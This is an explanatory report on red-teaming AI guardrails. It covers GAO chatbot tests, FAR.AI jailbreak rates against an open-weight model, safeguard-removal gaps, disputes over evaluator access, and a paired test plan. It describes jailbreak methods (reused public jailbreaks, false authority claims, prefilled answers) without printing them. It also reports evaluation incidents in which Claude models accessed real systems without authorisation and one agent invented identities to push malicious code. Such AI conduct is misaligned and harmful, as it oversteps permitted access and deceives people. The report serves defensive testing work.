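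Each platform took less than 12 hours. None of the information was new, but the chatbots combined it into workable plans much faster than the weeks or months GAO thought this would otherwise take. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, a stricter test of usefulness than an automatic judge can provide.

The safeguards on all four platforms triggered, refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's testers got around them with common techniques. The testers changed their approach after being blocked, as a determined attacker would. A test that recorded only whether the safeguards triggered would have given all four products a good result.

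The tests prove that each product had a weakness, but they don't support ranking the products. GAO labels the platforms A to D in its results without saying which is which, and the platforms didn't all produce the same kind of plan. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It didn't test the models without their guardrails, so its results can't show how much protection the guardrails added.

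GAO's results are consistent with FAR.AI's finding that Fable 5 withstood its attacks. GAO probably tested an earlier Claude model, since Fable 5 came out only on June 9. The planned attacks on the grid, one involving a drone and the other firearms, also fall outside the five domains on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Timm and colleagues note that developers have put most of their effort into safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks.

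## Which configuration to test when deployments differ

GAO tested chatbots in the form the public uses. The same model may also be available through an API, inside another company's product or, if its developer publishes the weights, as a download. The guardrails differ between these forms of access, so a test result for one may be a poor predictor of security in the others.

| How people reach the model | Guardrails an attacker meets | Most relevant test |
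|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Only those the attacker chooses to keep | The bare model, and a copy with its refusals removed |
| API without a system prompt | The provider's classifiers, if it runs any | The API as sold |
| The developer's own app | The provider's classifiers, system prompt and fallback | The app |
| Another company's product | The provider's API guardrails and the company's own | That product, with its tools |

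### Downloaded weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, so the bare-model result describes a real deployment. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. It refused every direct request for harmful help with cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but under attack it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

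The team used three attacks, none of which required expertise in machine learning.

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused public jailbreak | 100% | about 15 minutes | The user's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt |
| Pre-written start to the answer | 99.6% | about 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the model's response |

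The public jailbreak, written for an earlier DeepSeek model and shared on social media, worked on V4-Pro without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests or explain how they judged the answers, but small judging errors wouldn't change the conclusion when the rates are this high.

The team attacked the model through DeepSeek's official API, not a downloaded copy. If DeepSeek had filters running there, they stopped almost none of these attacks, and a download with the same weights should do no better. The difference matters more over time, because DeepSeek can block the public jailbreak on its API but can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

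Suppose a company builds a product on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and adds its own filter. The FAR.AI result means that the model's refusals will stop almost nothing once an attacker uses one of these methods, so the product depends almost entirely on the filter to stop the attack. It doesn't mean that 98% of attacks will beat the product. If the model complies with 99.6% of the attacks and the filter misses 5% of them, the limits given earlier put the system's failure rate between 4.6% and 5%. The overlap between the model's failures and the filter's, which makes this calculation so unreliable for other models, hardly matters here. The company can therefore estimate the failure rate by replaying the attacks against its filter and counting the misses.

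The company can also stop users from writing the system prompt or the start of the model's answer. That rules out two of the three attacks in the form FAR.AI used, but the remaining one worked every time. A filter could easily learn to recognise the exact text of that attack. Recognising reworded versions is harder, and FAR.AI's result doesn't show how well any filter would do it. The result also doesn't cover prompt injection, which may be the bigger danger for a product that reads customers' email.

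Open weights also let attackers try any number of jailbreaks on a downloaded copy, where no provider can ban them or keep records, and then use only the best ones on the product. They still can't practise against the company's filter this way, which is a reason to keep its details private. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use the downloaded model instead of attacking the product, so the filter lowers the risk from this company's product but not from the model's release.

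The bare model may not be the worst case. According to *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, also from FAR.AI, people can often get around a model's refusals with a small amount of extra training or by manipulating its activations. The toolkit measures how much more a model helps with harmful requests after such changes, and that gap often widens as models get larger. Even if DeepSeek-V4-Pro had resisted every jailbreak, a tester would have needed to try a copy with its refusals removed.

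### APIs and the products built on them

A company that builds on a closed model usually can't switch off the provider's guardrails. Its attackers can't either, so the company can assess its product with the guardrails on. It should test the product with its own system prompt, tools and fallback settings. Anthropic's claude.ai results can't replace this test, because they depend on a system prompt that API customers don't get.

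Results without classifiers may also mislead the company, because a guardrail can reduce harms it wasn't built to prevent. In long conversations, Mythos 5.1 occasionally gave technical help with systems for making or distributing child abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images. Anthropic found that this happened less often when production safeguards, such as its cyber classifiers, were on.

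If a deployed system can take actions as well as produce text, red teamers have to test it with that ability enabled. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, because attackers use it that way. All three authors work at Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, companies and governments.

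Attackers can choose which version of a system to attack. If a company offers its assistant on a website with a strict filter and also through a partner's app with a weak one, a good result for the website doesn't show that the app is secure. A company that can't afford to test every version should start with the least protected one open to the public.

### Comparisons that mix configurations

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on December 1, 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines four public benchmarks with the company's own adversarial tests. It rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate how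 a motivated attacker could use each model.

The design makes sense for that purpose. An attacker who downloads a model has no reason to add a filter, while an attacker who uses a closed model faces whatever filters its developer runs. Testing the closed model without those filters would mean testing a system that the public can't use.

But the index compares models together with any filters around them. Suppose two models each comply with 20% of a set of attacks, and the closed one sits behind a filter that misses a tenth of the attacks the model complies with. The closed model will score 2% and the open one 20%, although their refusal training is equally good. That comparison is right for an attacker deciding which model to use, but wrong for a company that plans to run the open model behind an equally good filter, because the two products would then be equally secure.

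This is a problem for the index because Artificial Analysis also wants it to help users and decision-makers choose models for their own purposes. A business that protects its open-weight model with a classifier won't find its configuration in the ranking. The design also doesn't cover everything a motivated attacker could do, such as removing an open model's refusals before asking it anything. The launch article discusses whether refusals came from the API or from the model. Readers who want to compare models rather than services can use that breakdown alongside the overall score.

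The same question applies to Scale's figures. In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts to six models. A language model judged an answer to be a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for an open-weight model. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

With this many prompts, chance can't explain a gap between 44% and 1%. The gap could come from refusal training, filters on the closed models' APIs, or both, and the percentages don't show which. Oathout and colleagues mainly use the result to argue that if a closed model refuses to tell a developer how a port scanner works, the developer loses help while an attacker turns to a more permissive model. That argument holds whichever layer caused the refusal. A buyer who wants to know how the open model would perform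 behind a filter needs another test.

Even results from one benchmark can come from different configurations. SimpleSafetyTests is a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, its scores come from a leaderboard that ran the models without a system prompt, whereas the original study tested each model under two system-prompt conditions. The same model may therefore score differently on the leaderboard and in the study because of the prompt.

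### The dispute over access

To measure what a guardrail contributes, testers have to switch it off. Outsiders can do this on a model with open weights, but they need the developer's cooperation on a closed one.

OpenAI let some outside evaluators test GPT-5 without its normal safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists three kinds of access: the API with its normal filters, the API with safety filters disabled, and a helpful-only or base model. After release, evaluators could publish without OpenAI's approval if they had run their tests independently on the deployed model. That condition favours tests with the filters on, because the public never gets the other versions.

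Events in summer 2026 strengthened the case for caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and an outside evaluator's environment had an internet connection that it shouldn't have had. The UK AI Security Institute then reported an incident from its own tests, in which it had disabled the cyber safeguards and intentionally allowed internet access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and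 investigators found no real-world harm.

Anthropic requires external evaluations to keep the blocking classifiers on, but allows exceptions. It paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and later resumed them under stricter conditions. As of August 31, outside cyber evaluators still worked with reduced safeguards, because a classifier that blocks the task prevents them from measuring what the model can do. In return, Anthropic asks them to use a sealed test environment, check it for ways out before each evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor every run as it happens.

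These exceptions don't settle the dispute, because a capability test with safeguards off doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, as a paired test does. Keeping the classifiers on protects the public if a powerful model misbehaves during testing or reaches people who would misuse it. But outsiders then can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, or how much protection would remain if someone got past the filter. As a compromise, the developer could run the outsiders' attacks on the unguarded model and return only the scores, though the outsiders would have to trust that the developer ran the test properly.

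### What embedded assessors may examine

Developers have recently begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR's first report from this access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, not about jailbreaks. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing material.

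OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says the four will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Two of them have narrower plans. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Neither plan includes measuring how many jailbreaks the filters stop.

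NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. To measure a model's security separately from the effect of its guardrails, employee-level access matters less than permission to run the same attacks with the classifiers on and off and to publish both results.

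*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. A tester who gets only the final model shortly before release can't check this coverage.

### What official bodies ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign its safety chapter to give independent evaluators access to two versions of a model. One is the most capable version on the market, and the other is the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Under the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to meet the code, outside evaluators test a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. This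 can separate what the model is able to do from what it will do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations measure a system's performance under conditions similar to those in which they will deploy it.

An evaluator could attack the least protected version with one set of prompts and the deployed system with another. This would satisfy both documents, but the evaluator would not learn what the guardrails contribute.

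The UK AI Security Institute has come closer to testing the layers separately. Ticong reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers non-public configurations, early versions of its safeguards and data from its classifiers while they looked for ways around the protections. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. But this access depends on the company's consent. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first such omission for an Anthropic model. The exclusion may have been brief, because *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November system card, lists a section on the institute's testing among the alignment results.

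### A test plan for a layered system

A developer with full access can combine a paired replay, which the control-room study only partly achieved, with adaptive attacks. The developer first has to decide how many configurations to test. Five guardrails that can each be on or off give 2⁵, or 32, combinations, but twelve are enough for most purposes. These are the bare model, the full system, five versions that add one guardrail to the bare model, and five that remove one from the full system. The additions show what each guardrail can do alone, and the removals show whether it is still needed alongside the other four.

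The tester then replays the same list of attacks on every configuration, with the same number of attempts, and records the result of each attack. The table shows invented results for a product with two guardrails.

| Configuration | Successful attacks, of 500 replayed | Adaptive teams that succeeded, of 10 | Harmless requests refused, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| With system prompt | 60 | 9 | 20 |
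| With classifier | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| With both | 12 | 5 | 40 |

The system prompt alone stops 40 of the replayed attacks that beat the bare model. Adding it to the classifier stops only three more attacks than the classifier alone and causes ten extra refusals, so the developer might decide to rewrite the prompt. The replay results alone would also overstate the product's security, since half the teams that adapted their attacks still got through.

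Recording each attack separately shows how the failures overlap, and it makes the comparison more precise. Let b be the number of attacks that beat only the bare model, c the number that beat only the guarded system, and n the total. Then

fall in the attack success rate = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose 10 of the 500 attacks succeed against both the bare model and the full system, 90 succeed against only the bare model, and two succeed against only the full system. The guardrails lower the attack success rate by 17.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The true margin is wider if many of the attacks are variations on one idea. The two attacks that worked only with guardrails are worth running several more times. They may have succeeded by chance, but if they keep working, a guardrail is probably making the system weaker.

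For the adaptive stage, the tester should assign teams to configurations at random, with no team attacking more than one, because a team that had already attacked the bare model would have had practice before it started on the guarded one. Every team needs the same budget. The report should state that budget in attempts, hours and money, what the teams knew about the defences, and whether they could see when a guardrail had blocked them.

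Scale's grading rules help decide what counts as a success. Its graders score how harmful a request is before they read the answer, because a harmless answer makes the request look innocent. They then ask what the user would still have to supply to cause harm, and score the conversation as a whole in case several partial answers add up to a working tool. The same working scanner is rated medium if the user asked to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. Scale also writes four versions of each topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Running all four on every configuration would reveal a guardrail that reacts to the topic rather than the level of risk.

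Each log entry should show which layer stopped an attack and which model answered. When outsiders tested Fable 5 in Claude Code, the software recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model's answers they were grading.

Runs with safeguards off need the containment that Anthropic now asks of its partners. Anthropic advises telling the model that it should not access the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. In the July incidents, Claude had been told it was offline when it wasn't, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. A monitor that ends dangerous runs is also a guardrail, so the tester should count the runs the monitor stops separately from those the model refused.

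A company that builds on a closed API can follow the same plan by treating the provider's API as the base and measuring what its own system prompt, filters and permission checks add. It won't learn how much of the API's resistance to attacks comes from the provider's classifiers, but it will know which of its own guardrails are worth keeping.

Results should come with the exact model version, system prompt, classifier versions, thresholds, tools, reasoning settings and dates. After any of these change, the tester can replay the old attacks with little effort. A new model or classifier also calls for new adaptive attacks. The tester should add successful attacks to the replay list but hide some of them from the people who train the filters, since a filter trained on the whole list can score perfectly without getting better at stopping new attacks. If the test itself changes, the tester needs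 to rerun it on earlier versions. When Anthropic replaced some tasks in its automated cyber test, it reran the test on four models so that their scores would be comparable.

Testers may have to retest often. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic changed Fable's classifiers or released a new version of the model at least four times.
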